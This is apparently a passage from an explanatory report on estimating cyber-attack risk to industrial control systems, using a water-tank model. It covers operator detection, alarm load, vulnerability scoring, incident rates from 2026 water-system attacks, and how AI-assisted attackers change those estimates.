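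*Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment* describes a simulation built around a similar check using patients' answers, which, like the gauge, don't pass through the network. An attacker took over three patients' monitors one after another. The screens showed critically low blood pressure, but what the patients told the nursing staff contradicted the readings.

Some useful operator reports are not based on an instrument reading. In an exercise described by Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE, 2020), an operator detected a cyberattack by knowing how the reactor normally behaves. An analyst can treat such reports like a detector's alarms, using the control room log to estimate how often operators report something odd in normal times and exercises to estimate how often they do so under attack.

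### Labels that retrain a detector

Operators can also improve the detectors by investigating each alarm and labelling it "attack" or "false alarm". Adding the labelled data to a detector's training records teaches it to distinguish the two better.

Because attacks are rare, staff can make few mistakes in labelling alarms and still produce more wrong "attack" labels than correct ones. In a million hours, one of the tank's detectors gives 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. If staff recognise every real attack and wrongly label just 1% of the false alarms as attacks, they produce 90 correct "attack" labels and about 100 wrong ones.

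If staff check only the alarms, the labelled records leave out every attack that the detector missed. Suppose that intruders also spend 100 hours in the controller using a method that the detector can't distinguish from normal operation. It alarms in about one of those hours, as it would in any 100 normal hours. Of the 200 compromised hours, it has now flagged 91 and missed 109. The labelled records contain only the 91 flagged hours, so the detection rate appears to be 100% when it is 46%. If the plant labels every quiet hour as normal for retraining, it also trains the detector to treat the 109 missed hours as normal.

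Medical statisticians call this verification bias, which arises when only patients who test positive get a definitive examination. The labels can't give the detector's detection rate, but they still give a good estimate of its false-alarm rate, because staff see every false alarm and nearly all hours are normal.

Checking some quiet hours at random removes the bias but takes many inspections. If staff inspected 1 quiet hour in 100, they would make about 9,900 inspections and find about one of the 109 missed hours. Each one they found would count as 100, so finding one more or one fewer would greatly change the result. Staged attacks give a steadier figure for much less work, but only for the methods someone thought to stage.

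### Human error and response time

The operator's own reliability also belongs in the model. Human reliability analysis estimates how often people fail at a task. The analyst splits the task into steps, such as noticing a problem, deciding what to do and doing it. Each step gets a basic error probability p, which the analyst adjusts for conditions such as stress, training and the quality of the display. One way to adjust it multiplies the odds of an error by a factor S:

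adjusted probability = pS / (1 − p + pS)

Suppose the operator has a 1% chance of failing to recognise that the tank is filling dangerously. If stress doubles the odds of failure and a misleading screen multiplies them by ten, the combined multiplier S is 20 and the chance of failure rises to 17%. Adding a second operator helps little if both look at the same misleading screen.

The earlier overflow calculation assumed that the operator always recognises the problem eventually. If 17% of operators never do, the share of late responses rises from 22% to 35%. With a safety trip that the attacker can disable in 1 case in 10, the chance that a compromise leads to an overflow rises from 2.4% to 3.9%.

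A false screen can also slow the operators who do respond. If it lengthens the mean response time from one hour to three, the share of late responses becomes e^(−1.5/3), or 61%, and the chance of an overflow rises to 6.6%. The operator modules in dynamic probabilistic risk assessment need response times like these as inputs.

Researchers are collecting such data, mostly for nuclear plants. *ATIM* (2026) models how long operators take to act in a digital control room. Its experiment recorded the mouse movements and response times of people who read a procedure and checked values on a simulated control panel. Data of that kind are more useful for modeling routine steps than for modeling when an operator starts to doubt what the screen shows.

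Other work uses Rancor, a simplified nuclear simulator. *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) analyses how professional operators and students differ on it. Students are easier to recruit, but a risk model built on their errors could be inaccurate for a real crew. *Cyberattack Scenarios for the Rancor Microworld Simulator* (Makrakis, 2022) adds cyberattacks so that researchers can record how operators respond.

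### Operators under simulated attack

The most detailed experiment on falsified screens comes from Sandia National Laboratories. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) describes how two operators on a full simulator of a pressurised water reactor faced two types of accident in which the reactor loses cooling water. In one, two valves that should stay closed opened gradually, and in the other, a relief valve stuck open.

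The crew went through each accident once with true readings and twice with falsified ones that looked normal. Unrelated malfunctions between these runs kept the crew from guessing what was coming. The researchers expected the falsified readings to make the plant less safe, increase the operators' workload and lower their ratings of their own performance.

None of this happened to a measurable degree. The core had enough cooling in every run, and neither workload nor self-rated performance differed significantly. The operators said their job is to follow the procedures and that diagnosis comes after the plant is stable. They noticed that some indicators looked wrong and joked that one case could be a cyberattack.

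The result is weaker evidence than it appears. All four runs with falsified readings ended safely, but that is compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%. The crew had two people instead of the usual five or so. They had also seen the true readings first, so practice may have hidden the effect of the false ones. The operators spent the first day trying to diagnose the faults and later just followed the procedures.

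The simulator's logs also record that the automatic safety systems took some of the actions that kept the plant safe, so the experiment doesn't show that the operators would have managed alone. An analyst who wants to use a similar result to set the operator's response time for the tank should first check what the safety trip did.

In IFE's exercise, too, operators brought the plant to a safe state with their existing safety procedures. But the control room received little information about the condition of the computer systems, and it lacked a common language with the security centre. IFE (2023) also reports interviews with 20 nuclear operators and operational managers from four crews in the United States and Sweden. Their security training covered passwords, phishing emails and USB sticks, and some of it covered signs of tampering with plant equipment, though the content varied between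 crews.

Pilots offer a comparison from another field. *Safety vs. Security* (2019) summarises a study in which pilots became less able to monitor the flight during an attack on ground-based navigation systems, and warnings helped. It also describes work in which researchers inserted several attacks into one flight and pilots noticed most but not all of them. These pilots may have expected trouble, as people in experiments often do.

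Electricity operators have also practised with false data. In a training session described in *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*, two operators worked normally for five minutes before trainers fed in erroneous data from a power company's stations. The operators had to notice the problem, contact the company and find the source, while researchers measured their workload, heart rate and eye movements. A session with one pair of operators can reveal a missing phone number or a confusing screen, but it can't provide a distribution of response times.

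### Too many alarms

An operator who handles many tanks has to deal with their alarms one after another. Suppose one operator looks after 100 tanks with two detectors each. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the 200 detectors give two false alarms an hour. If checks take 20 minutes on average, the operator can handle three an hour. When alarms arrive at random, check times are exponential and the operator takes alarms in order, the mean time from an alarm to the end of its check is

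mean response time = 1 / (checks possible per hour − alarms per hour)

This gives 1 / (3 − 2), or one hour, the response time used for the tank so far. If the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.33%, alarms arrive at 2.67 an hour and the mean response time rises to three hours. The chance of an overflow after a compromise then rises from 2.4% to 6.6%, as it did with the falsified screen. An attacker could cause the same increase by triggering 16 harmless alarms a day. At three alarms an hour, the queue grows without limit.

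The operator can reduce the effect by checking the fullest tanks first instead of taking alarms in order. Alarm rationalisation, which removes or downgrades alarms that need no action, shortens the queue. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes an experiment on rationalisation with 92 volunteers in a simulated control room of a formaldehyde plant. One of the four groups of 23 worked without rationalisation for comparison.

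Experiments on people sorting computer-security alerts, none of whom were running a plant, give mixed results. In one, 51 participants classified simulated alerts, of which either 50% or 96% were false. Those who saw fewer false alarms were 39% faster, and their "malicious" verdicts were right about 60% more often. Random guesses would also be right more often when half the alerts are real, which explains some of the difference in correct verdicts but not the difference in speed. Another experiment, with 172 psychology students, found no difference in performance when the reliability of the detection software varied between 60%, 80% and 95%.

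Rare attacks are hard to spot even without a queue. In a simulated search for attack signatures in internet traffic, participants were less likely to detect a signature as time went on and when signatures were rarer.

### Trusting the estimate too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a computer reports without checking it. During the replay attack on the tank, an operator who believed the risk model's estimate of 1 in 10 million would have no reason to visit the gauge, the one instrument that would reveal the attack.

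Evidence from nuclear control rooms suggests that training helps operators catch software errors. Some modern control rooms use computerised procedures, which check for the operator whether a measurement meets a condition. At a training centre, unlicensed operators noticed when the software wrongly reported that a condition was not met, but didn't notice when it wrongly reported that a condition was met. In a follow-up at a plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything and didn't make this mistake. Their plant's rules required this, and their training had covered it. However, confirming the software's steps adds to the shift supervisor's workload.

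The unlicensed operators' mistake is the more dangerous one for the tank. A wrong warning prompts a check that exposes the error, but nobody checks after a wrong reassurance. Regular gauge readings protect against this if their schedule doesn't depend on the program's estimate. The operator can also record each reading before the program displays its estimate.

A plant can test whether operators follow good advice and reject bad advice. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a way to do this for electricity grids, in a replica of a utility's control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The method covers one participant at a time working with a recommender program, so it leaves out colleagues who might question the advice.

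The design of the display also affects what operators can add. Smidts and colleagues built a prototype that adds two panels to the ordinary control room display. One shows whether the software attributes an event to an attack or to an equipment fault, and the other guides the response. Operators can open a component's entry to see its details and the state of its security tools. They can also check the software's attribution against the ordinary display, although an attacker might falsify that display as well.

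### Running the plant by hand

If operators no longer trust the controller, they may need to run the process without it. In a 2026 survey of 696 industrial security practitioners by the SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, only 15% said their critical processes could fully sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said theirs could do so partially, and 40% did not know (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*).

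SANS also surveyed security executives, who were more confident. All who answered expected production to continue if the company's office IT were fully compromised, and 62% expected it to run temporarily on manual controls. The comparison isn't exact, because the executives answered a different question and their sample was smaller.

Loss of manual skill could explain the 15%, since people who rarely run a process by hand get worse at it. But the survey didn't test skill, and a plant may also lack hand-operated valves or enough staff to work them. That 40% of respondents didn't know suggests that many plants have never tried.

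Operators are often absent from exercises as well. Frontline staff and plant managers must attend 58% of the executives' exercises, compared with 83% for the office IT security team. SANS's *2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025) found that organisations that included frontline technicians in exercises were nearly 1.7 times as likely to report strong readiness. This is a correlation between two survey answers, and well-run companies may simply do both.

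In an older survey, from 2023, SANS found that 56% of organisations had a documented and rehearsed plan for running at reduced capacity or by hand during a cyber incident. This figure is higher, but having a plan is easier than sustaining safe production for two days, so the two figures don't show a decline.

The tank's operator needs to be able to cut the pump's power at a local switch within 1.5 hours. One timed drill would show how long that takes.

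### When acting on the estimate changes the data

When operators act on the estimate, their actions affect the data used to update it. Suppose an operator sees a 45% probability that the controller is compromised and cuts the pump's power. In the tank's Bayesian network, a compromised controller orders dangerous filling half the time, so the absence of such an order is normally evidence against compromise, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5. If the program infers the controller's orders from whether the pump is running, it lowers the probability from 45% to 29%. But the pump stopped because the operator cut its power, so the stop is not evidence about the controller. The program has to log the operator's action as the cause and leave the estimate at 45%.

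The same problem affects the long-term record. With 10 cubic metres free and a trip that an attacker might reach, a 45% probability of compromise means a 3% chance of overflow, or about 30 overflows in 1,000 such occasions. If the operators quickly lower the water each time until 60 cubic metres are free, they will see only about two. An analyst comparing the forecast with the record would conclude that the model exaggerates the danger more than tenfold. If the analyst then lowered the forecast to match, operators would stop lowering the water and the overflows would return.

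To avoid this, the plant needs to store the estimate from before the operators acted, what they did and when. The analyst can then compare the outcomes with the forecast for a tank whose level the operators had lowered. The record still can't show what would have happened if nobody had acted, and no owner would leave a suspected attack alone to find out. A simulator can run the scenario both with and without the action.

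If staff investigate only when the model's estimate is high, they find intruders mainly in cases the model has already flagged, which is another form of verification bias.

### The case for leaving operators out

An engineer might object that operators should receive the risk estimate but not contribute to it, because their input makes it slower and less objective. Software can combine two alarms in a fraction of a second, while a person has to walk to a gauge and may misread it.

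The walk delays the response. If it takes half an hour and the operator does nothing else until it is over, only one hour remains before the overflow, and late responses rise from 22% to 37%. At a 45% probability of compromise, the chance of an overflow rises from 1.1% to 1.8%. *Gather or Act?* (2026) addresses when more evidence is worth the wait in incident response for cyber-physical systems. Cutting the pump's power before the walk avoids most of the delay but interrupts filling, which may be acceptable for a water tank and very expensive for a chemical plant.

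Survey figures also give a reason to include operators in risk models. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that dedicated industrial detection tools found 38% of the incidents in the 2026 SANS survey, and human operators noticed 20%. Several of the survey's seven sponsors sell monitoring tools. The figures cover only incidents that somebody found, and the survey doesn't show how many of the operators' 20% the tools would have missed. Still, a model that ignored operators would leave out a substantial source of detections.

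The charge of subjectivity applies mostly to opinions, and less to readings. The 20% chance that the tank's gauge would agree with a compromised sensor is a judgement, because nobody has measured it. If the true figure were between 10% and 40%, a disagreement would still put the probability of compromise between 91% and 94%, while an agreement would put it between 8% and 25%. An operator who finds a mismatch can therefore act on it without knowing the exact figure, but one who finds a match needs a better estimate before relying on it.

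## Where do the attack probabilities come from?

The tank's risk figure starts from a 1 in 10,000 chance that an attacker has compromised the controller. An analyst chose that probability, and another analyst could reasonably choose one ten times higher or lower.

### How much rests on the starting figure

| Starting probability | After one alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 0.09% |

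After one alarm, the estimate is still nearly proportional to the starting figure. An alarm multiplies the odds by 90, so if two analysts start a hundredfold apart, the lower one needs slightly more than one alarm to reach the other's starting estimate. A long run of independent evidence would bring their estimates together, but the tank overflows after 1.5 hours and its detectors report once an hour, so the analysts may see only one or two readings before then.

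In the dynamic Bayesian network, the analyst's starting probability no longer matters after a day without alarms, but the result still depends on the assumed rate of new compromises. At the assumed rate of one in a million per hour, or about 0.9% a year, three alarms in a row from one detector gave a 45% probability of compromise. The probability would be 89% at ten times that rate and 7.5% at a tenth of it. The analyst still has to supply the rate, but incident records might at least contain a figure per plant and year.

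### What incident records can supply

An analyst estimates the rate by dividing the number of compromises by the number of plants and the length of the period. The 2026 attacks on US water systems show how uncertain both counts can be.

In April 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency and other agencies warned that Iranian-affiliated attackers were exploiting control equipment at water and wastewater plants, and in some cases disrupting it (EPA, 2026). At the end of July, a coordinated attack on water systems in multiple states led some utilities to issue boil-water notices and switch to manual operation (Lyngaas, 2026).

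The counts then diverged. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems* cites the FBI and EPA figure of at least seven states since 27 July and mentions more than 30 systems in Minnesota alone. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* bases its count on unnamed sources. CISA later said that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July, the first public federal count after months of piecemeal state reports, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). By October, Greig's *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (2026) referred to hundreds of systems.

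These figures can all be right because they cover different periods and kinds of event. "Targeted" is also a loose word. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* lists changed passwords, reassigned network addresses, boil-water notices and manual operation among the effects. In the tank's model, a controller is compromised if an attacker changed its password, but not if the attacker only probed it from outside.

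The number of plants matters just as much. Suppose that the country has 50,000 water systems and attackers compromised 100 of them in July. That is 0.2% in a month, or about 2.7 in a million per hour. If all 100 were among 2,000 systems with a controller open to the internet, the rate for those 2,000 was 5% in a month, 25 times higher. The rate for a tank whose controller is not on the internet could be well below both. An analyst can't sort plants this way without knowing what equipment each one has. Greig reports that only 7 of 22 US federal civilian agencies had fully met a requirement to list their networked OT and similar devices, about two years after the deadline.

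Many owners have the opposite problem, a record with no incidents. Suppose that 1,000 plants like the tank report no compromise for a year. At the assumed rate of one in a million per hour, they should have had about 8.8 compromises. If plants discovered and reported every compromise, the clean record would be strong evidence that the assumed rate is too high. But if they discover and report only one in five, the expected number of reports is 1.75 and the chance of seeing none is 17%, so the clean record is only weak evidence against that rate.

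Under-reporting on that scale is plausible. Couce Vieira, Houmb and Rios Insua (2014) note in *A Graphical Adversarial Risk Analysis Model for Oil and Gas Drilling Cybersecurity* that organisations are reluctant to disclose intrusion attempts. Governments can also be slow to disclose them. According to the SANS Institute, pro-Russian hackers tried to disable a heat and power plant in western Sweden in the spring of 2025, but the country's civil defence minister disclosed it only in April 2026. An attack rate calculated from public reports at the end of 2025 would have left it out.

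### Asking experts

When there are few records to draw on, analysts ask experts. In a Delphi study, experts give their estimates separately, discuss where they disagree and then estimate again. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used this method to ask nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change a particular kind of attack.

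The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or of attempts per year, than about probabilities, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds. Part of the reason is that a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attempts has no upper limit. This disagreement makes the tank's hourly rate harder to estimate, because the rate depends directly on how many people try. The experts also differed a great deal in how sure they were of their own ranges.

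Someone then has to combine the experts' estimates. Suppose three experts put the chance that the tank's controller is compromised at 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. The ordinary average is 0.037%, and one alarm raises it to 3.2%. The geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.01%, and one alarm raises it to 0.9%. The ordinary average is right if each expert is equally likely to be the one who is right. The geometric mean gives less weight to a single high estimate. The choice changes the result more than threefold, and the operator's screen would not show which method was used.

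Murray and colleagues also tried using language models as simulated experts. The models' probability estimates closely followed those of the human experts, but the models often gave lower estimates of quantities and stated narrower ranges. The narrower ranges don't show that the models knew more. Simulated experts that learned from much the same text can be wrong together.

### Vulnerability scores

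Security teams have plenty of numerical data on software weaknesses. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly known weakness an identifier, and four systems score or sort the entries.

| System | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) | A severity score from 0 to 10 |
| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | The probability that someone will observe an attempt to exploit the weakness, anywhere, in the next 30 days |
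| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) | A list of weaknesses that attackers have already used |
| Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV) | A minimum probability that someone has already observed exploitation |

CVSS is the easiest to misuse, because analysts often rescale it and treat the result as a probability. In version 3.1 its exploitability part is

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

where AV stands for how remote the attacker can be, AC for how complex the attack is, PR for the access rights it needs and UI for whether another person has to do something. The highest possible value is 3.9. Cheimonidis and Rantos (2024), in *Dynamic Vulnerability Criticality Calculator for Industrial Control Systems*, adjust the ratings to suit a plant's layout and defences. If the tank's controller had a weakness with the top score, and the owner then made it reachable only from a neighbouring network,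 AV would fall from 0.85 to 0.62 and E to 2.8.

Their method then divides the tank's score by the highest score, which gives 0.73. This ratio is not a 73% chance of a successful attack. Cheimonidis and Rantos call it a vulnerability score and intend to multiply it by a separate threat probability, which still needs a source.

EPSS produces a probability, which its maintainers update every day. According to the NIST white paper *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), its machine-learning model uses several thousand inputs and learns from attack activity that a few security companies' sensors detect on the networks of their business customers. This suits an office better than a water works, because an attack on a pump controller at a small utility may pass none of those sensors. A low score for an industrial vulnerability can therefore mean either that few people exploit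 it or that few sensors would detect the attacks.

The score also refers to exploitation attempts anywhere in the world, successful or not. Suppose the tank's controller has a weakness with an EPSS score of 1%, and a wave of attacks on that weakness would reach 1 plant in 500. The chance that the wave reaches the tank in the next month is then 1% × 0.2%, or 1 in 50,000. The analyst had to guess the 1 in 500, which is at least as important as the EPSS score.

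EPSS's maintainers deliberately leave out whether attackers have used a weakness before. When they tried including it, the model gave low scores to every weakness without a recorded attack, which made it poor at predicting new attacks. Without that information, EPSS scores are too low for weaknesses that attackers already use. CISA's KEV list is meant to cover those, but it includes only weaknesses that have a CVE identifier, affect systems used by the US government or critical infrastructure, and have a remedy such as a patch or workaround. In December 2024 it held 1,228 of about 260,000 known weaknesses, or 0.5%. An earlier study estimated that attackers exploit about 5%.

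Mell and Spring proposed LEV to fill some of the gap. They split the time since a weakness received its first EPSS score into 30-day windows. The chance that nobody observed exploitation in one window is 1 minus the score at its start. Multiplying these chances across all the windows gives the chance that nobody ever observed it, and subtracting the result from 1 gives

LEV ≥ 1 − Π over i of [1 − EPSSᵢ × (wᵢ / 30)]

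Here EPSSᵢ is the score at the start of window i, wᵢ is the window's length in days, and Π means the terms are multiplied together. Every window lasts 30 days except perhaps the last. The formula uses ≥ because EPSS scores are too low once a weakness has been exploited.

In Mell and Spring's example, a weakness in a website plug-in never scored above 0.16 in any of its 20 windows, yet its LEV is 0.70 because many small chances add up. Small errors in the scores also add up. Twenty windows at 5% each give a LEV of 64%, but if the true figure were 2.5%, the LEV should be 40%. Mell and Spring list such miscalibration as a possible source of error, along with the assumption that windows are independent. They write that LEV's margin of error is unknown because the exploitation data needed to test it are not public. When they compared LEV with CISA's KEV list, even a list of every weakness with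 a LEV above 10% contained no more than 60% of the KEV entries, because the huge number of low-scoring weaknesses includes many that attackers use.

None of the four systems covers the most common problem in the water attacks. Greig describes devices that should not have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and sat on networks with no internal barriers. These are setup faults, and most have no CVE identifier to score, so a plant could patch every listed weakness and still leave its controller open.

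### Rates that change

An attack rate can change within a month, whereas a pump bearing fails at much the same rate from year to year. Suppose attackers hit five water systems a month for five years and then 100 in one month. The average over the whole record is 6.6 a month, about a fifteenth of the current rate. An analyst can give recent months more weight, for instance by adding 80% of the old estimate of five to 20% of the newest month's count, which gives 24. This estimate reacts faster, but it also jumps whenever attacks cluster by chance, and it still rises only after the attacks have happened.

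Attackers also respond to defences. Couce Vieira and colleagues cite a finding from game theory that rational attackers tend to choose the least protected target. If neighbouring utilities take their controllers off the internet and the tank's owner doesn't, the tank's risk can rise even though nothing at the tank has changed, and its own record would show no reason for the increase.

In August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) reported in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI to write scripts aimed at a widely used family of industrial controllers and disguising the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies said that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop attack tools. They judged that the attackers were probably doing reconnaissance and preparing for later disruption.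 The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, likewise describes the activity as mainly testing and preparation, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

The advisory doesn't count the affected plants, so an analyst can use it to decide whether to raise or lower the attack rate, but not by how much. It also matters for other parts of the tank's model, because the controllers that attackers targeted include some built for safety functions. An owner whose safety trip runs on one of these should check whether anyone can reach it from the network.

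The disguise also makes attacks harder to detect. Suppose it cuts the detection rate from 90% to 30%, while cheaper attacks raise the starting probability from 0.01% to 0.1%. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 30 and raises the probability of compromise to 2.9%. An analyst who updated only the starting probability would get 8.3%, and one who updated neither figure would get 0.9%. An hour without an alarm would cut the odds of compromise by only about 30%, instead of 90%.

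People disagree about how much the AI matters here. Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) that the main lesson is to close the paths to critical systems. The water attacks support this, since they involved exposed devices and default passwords, which take little skill to exploit. But closing those paths would not return attack rates to their old level at better-protected plants, which a shortage of skilled attackers used to help protect.

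### What tests of AI attackers show

Laboratory results indicate that that shortage is ending quickly. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., November 2025) describes an AI system that ranked in the top ten during a 48-hour industrial security contest with more than 1,000 teams. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, September 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude helped develop attacks on the kind of controllers that water utilities use.

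The consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models in eight scenarios in an isolated industrial laboratory. The models met every objective and moved physical equipment. In one case, they got from the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, according to Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*. Research that Sabin (2026) covered a week later, in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, suggests similar capabilities.

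In December the UK's AI Security Institute said that two OpenAI models had, without human help, compromised a hardened simulation of a company network. The designers had not planted any route for an attacker to find. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The simulation was more like an office network than a plant network, but many intruders reach plant systems through the office network.

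An analyst can use the speeds directly to judge whether a detector is fast enough. If an intruder needs 16 minutes to reach the tank's control network and 1.5 hours to overfill the tank, the whole attack takes about an hour and three quarters. The single detector that needed three hourly alarms to reach 45% would be too slow. A detector that reported every five minutes might be fast enough, but it would have to raise far fewer false alarms per reading.

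The success rates are harder to use because they show what AI models can do when someone sets them a target in a laboratory. The number of people who will use such a model to attack a water tank depends on motives, costs, the developers' safeguards and the fear of getting caught.

### Estimating what AI changes

Murray and colleagues tried to connect such test results to real attacks. They built nine scenarios covering attackers of different skill levels, and divided the risk in each into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They first estimated a baseline with little or no use of AI, from threat reports, past cases and a review by one expert per scenario. They modelled the steps of each attack as a Bayesian network.

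The team then linked the four factors to two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which are standard sets of hacking tasks for testing AI models. Estimators were asked, for example, how many more attempts per year they would expect if AI could reliably do a given task. A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates and their uncertainty into a distribution of yearly damage.

Applied to the tank, with invented figures, the method might look like this.

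| Factor | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups attacking this kind of plant | 20 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 30 |
| Attempts that compromise a controller | 5% | 10% |
| Compromises per year among 1,000 plants | 10 | 120 |

The baseline comes to 1% per plant per year, close to the tank's assumed rate. No single change is large, but together they multiply the rate by 12. If each of the three multipliers could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the result could be wrong by a factor of eight. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and a factor of about 3.3 is a fairer range. But if the experts all read the same alarming reports, their errors are probably related.

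In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time of the study raised the estimated risk above the baseline. All four factors contributed, and no type of attacker consistently gained the most. The estimated risk was significantly higher still for AI that could do every task in the benchmarks. Models have improved a great deal since, so that estimate is now more relevant. The method can't estimate the risk from more capable AI, because a benchmark can't measure further improvement once a model has solved every task in it.

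Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Human experts assessed only one scenario, and language models produced the other AI estimates, with one expert checking for implausible values. Murray and colleagues do claim that the numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. An owner who thinks 40 groups is absurd can change that entry and leave the rest alone.

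Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that established tools, including CVSS and the FAIR method of simulating frequency and loss, were designed for human attackers whose abilities stay fairly stable. These tools don't account for an AI system that attacks by itself, or for abilities that improve so quickly that a weakness that was hard to exploit last year becomes easy. The tools also provide little detail on how a particular AI ability leads to a particular kind of attack.

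Jackson and colleagues see Bayesian networks as a partial remedy, though getting well-calibrated probabilities from experts remains difficult. They leave open how to check a model of events that have rarely happened, how finely to divide the scenarios, and who should maintain the model as AI changes. Malcolm Murray led the nine-scenario study and is also an author of this paper, so the paper is not an independent assessment of that study.

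### Can anyone put a number on an opponent?

Some specialists think that better estimates would not solve the problem, because the number itself is misconceived. Cox, the critic of risk matrices, made this case in 2008 against a formula that US agencies used for terrorism:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the loss. Cox argued that multiplying the three to get risk goes wrong when they depend on one another, as they do when the attacker is intelligent. Attackers look for weak targets and moments when the damage will be greatest, and they change their plans when the defender acts.

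Suppose the tank has only 10 cubic metres free for a tenth of the time and 30 for the rest, and an attacker could disable the safety trip in 1 case in 10. The chance that a compromise leads to an overflow is 6.6% when 10 cubic metres are free and 2.4% when 30 are, so the average over time is 2.8%. But an attacker who can read the level will wait until the tank is nearly full, so the right figure is 6.6%, more than twice the average.

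The formula can also misdirect spending. Suppose that 80% of past attacks came through a vendor's connection, where half succeed, and 20% through the office network, where a fifth succeed. Overall, 44% succeed. By the formula, closing the vendor's connection removes 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percentage points, or 91% of the risk. But if the attackers move to the office network, 20% of all attacks will succeed, and the risk will have fallen by only 55%.

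Adversarial risk analysis tries to meet this objection by modelling the attacker's choice. The nuclear game described earlier assumed that both players know the whole game. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender does not know what the attacker wants or believes, and describes those things with probabilities. The defender then works out what the attacker would do in each possible case. The share of cases in which attacking is the attacker's best option becomes the probability of an attack.

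Couce Vieira and colleagues applied this to an offshore drilling rig. The driller chooses how much protection to buy, whether to install a system that could identify the attacker, and whether to insure, accept or avoid the remaining risk. After an attack, the driller decides whether to stop drilling, at a cost, or carry on and risk worse damage. The attacker may wait for bad weather or a critical moment in the drilling, so the model covers the timing problem that the simple formula cannot handle.

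For the tank, suppose a criminal group would gain between $0 and $100,000 from a successful attack, and the owner considers every amount in that range equally likely. The group attacks if its expected gain exceeds the cost of the attack.

| Cost of an attack | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that the group attacks | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 5% | 60% | 3% |
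| $2,000 | 2.5% | 20% | 0.5% |
| $1,000 | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| $1,000 | 2.5% | 60% | 1.5% |

When an attack costs $2,000, halving the attacker's chance of success makes a successful attack six times less likely, because most groups stop trying. The formula would predict only a halving if the threat were held fixed. When AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the same protection makes a successful attack only 2.7 times less likely. An owner who measured the benefit of a protection before cheap AI tools arrived would therefore overestimate it now.

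The weakness is that the result depends on the attacker's assumed motives. The drilling model covers only one type of attacker, a criminal organisation after money, and its figures are only plausible. A group working for a hostile state may not care whether an attack on a water tank makes money. CISA and others have not firmly established who was behind the July attacks, so the owner would need at least two models of the attacker and would have to guess how much weight to give each.

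Idaho National Laboratory's consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering instead assumes that a determined attacker will get in, so it doesn't need a probability for that step. A team identifies the few events that would do the organisation the most serious harm, traces the equipment and information each one depends on, and works out how an attacker could cause it. The team then changes the plant, physically where possible, so that this can't happen.

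The tank's owner could fit an overflow pipe that carries excess water safely to a drain. If the pipe is blocked 1 time in 1,000, a compromise leads to a harmful spill in 0.0024% of cases instead of 2.4%. Even if compromises then became a hundred times more common than expected, harmful spills would be ten times rarer than before, a reduction that no better estimate of the attack rate could achieve.

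This approach works very well for a tank, which needs only an overflow pipe. It works less well for a chemical reactor, where removing a hazard may mean rebuilding the process, or for harms that nobody ranked among the worst. The water attacks of 2026 caused boil-water notices and manual operation, which an overflow pipe would not have prevented. Interest in limiting the damage from attacks is still growing. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, argues that the ability to keep operating should be a central aim of US policy on AI security.

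Defenders of quantification can accept most of this and still want the numbers. They would report the tank's estimate after one alarm as a range, from 0.09% to 8.3%, and check whether the decision changes within that range, which it often doesn't. For example, isolating the safety trip makes an overflow after a compromise eleven times less likely at every starting probability, while making the trip ten times more reliable barely helps, so an owner can rank those two options without knowing how often attackers get in.

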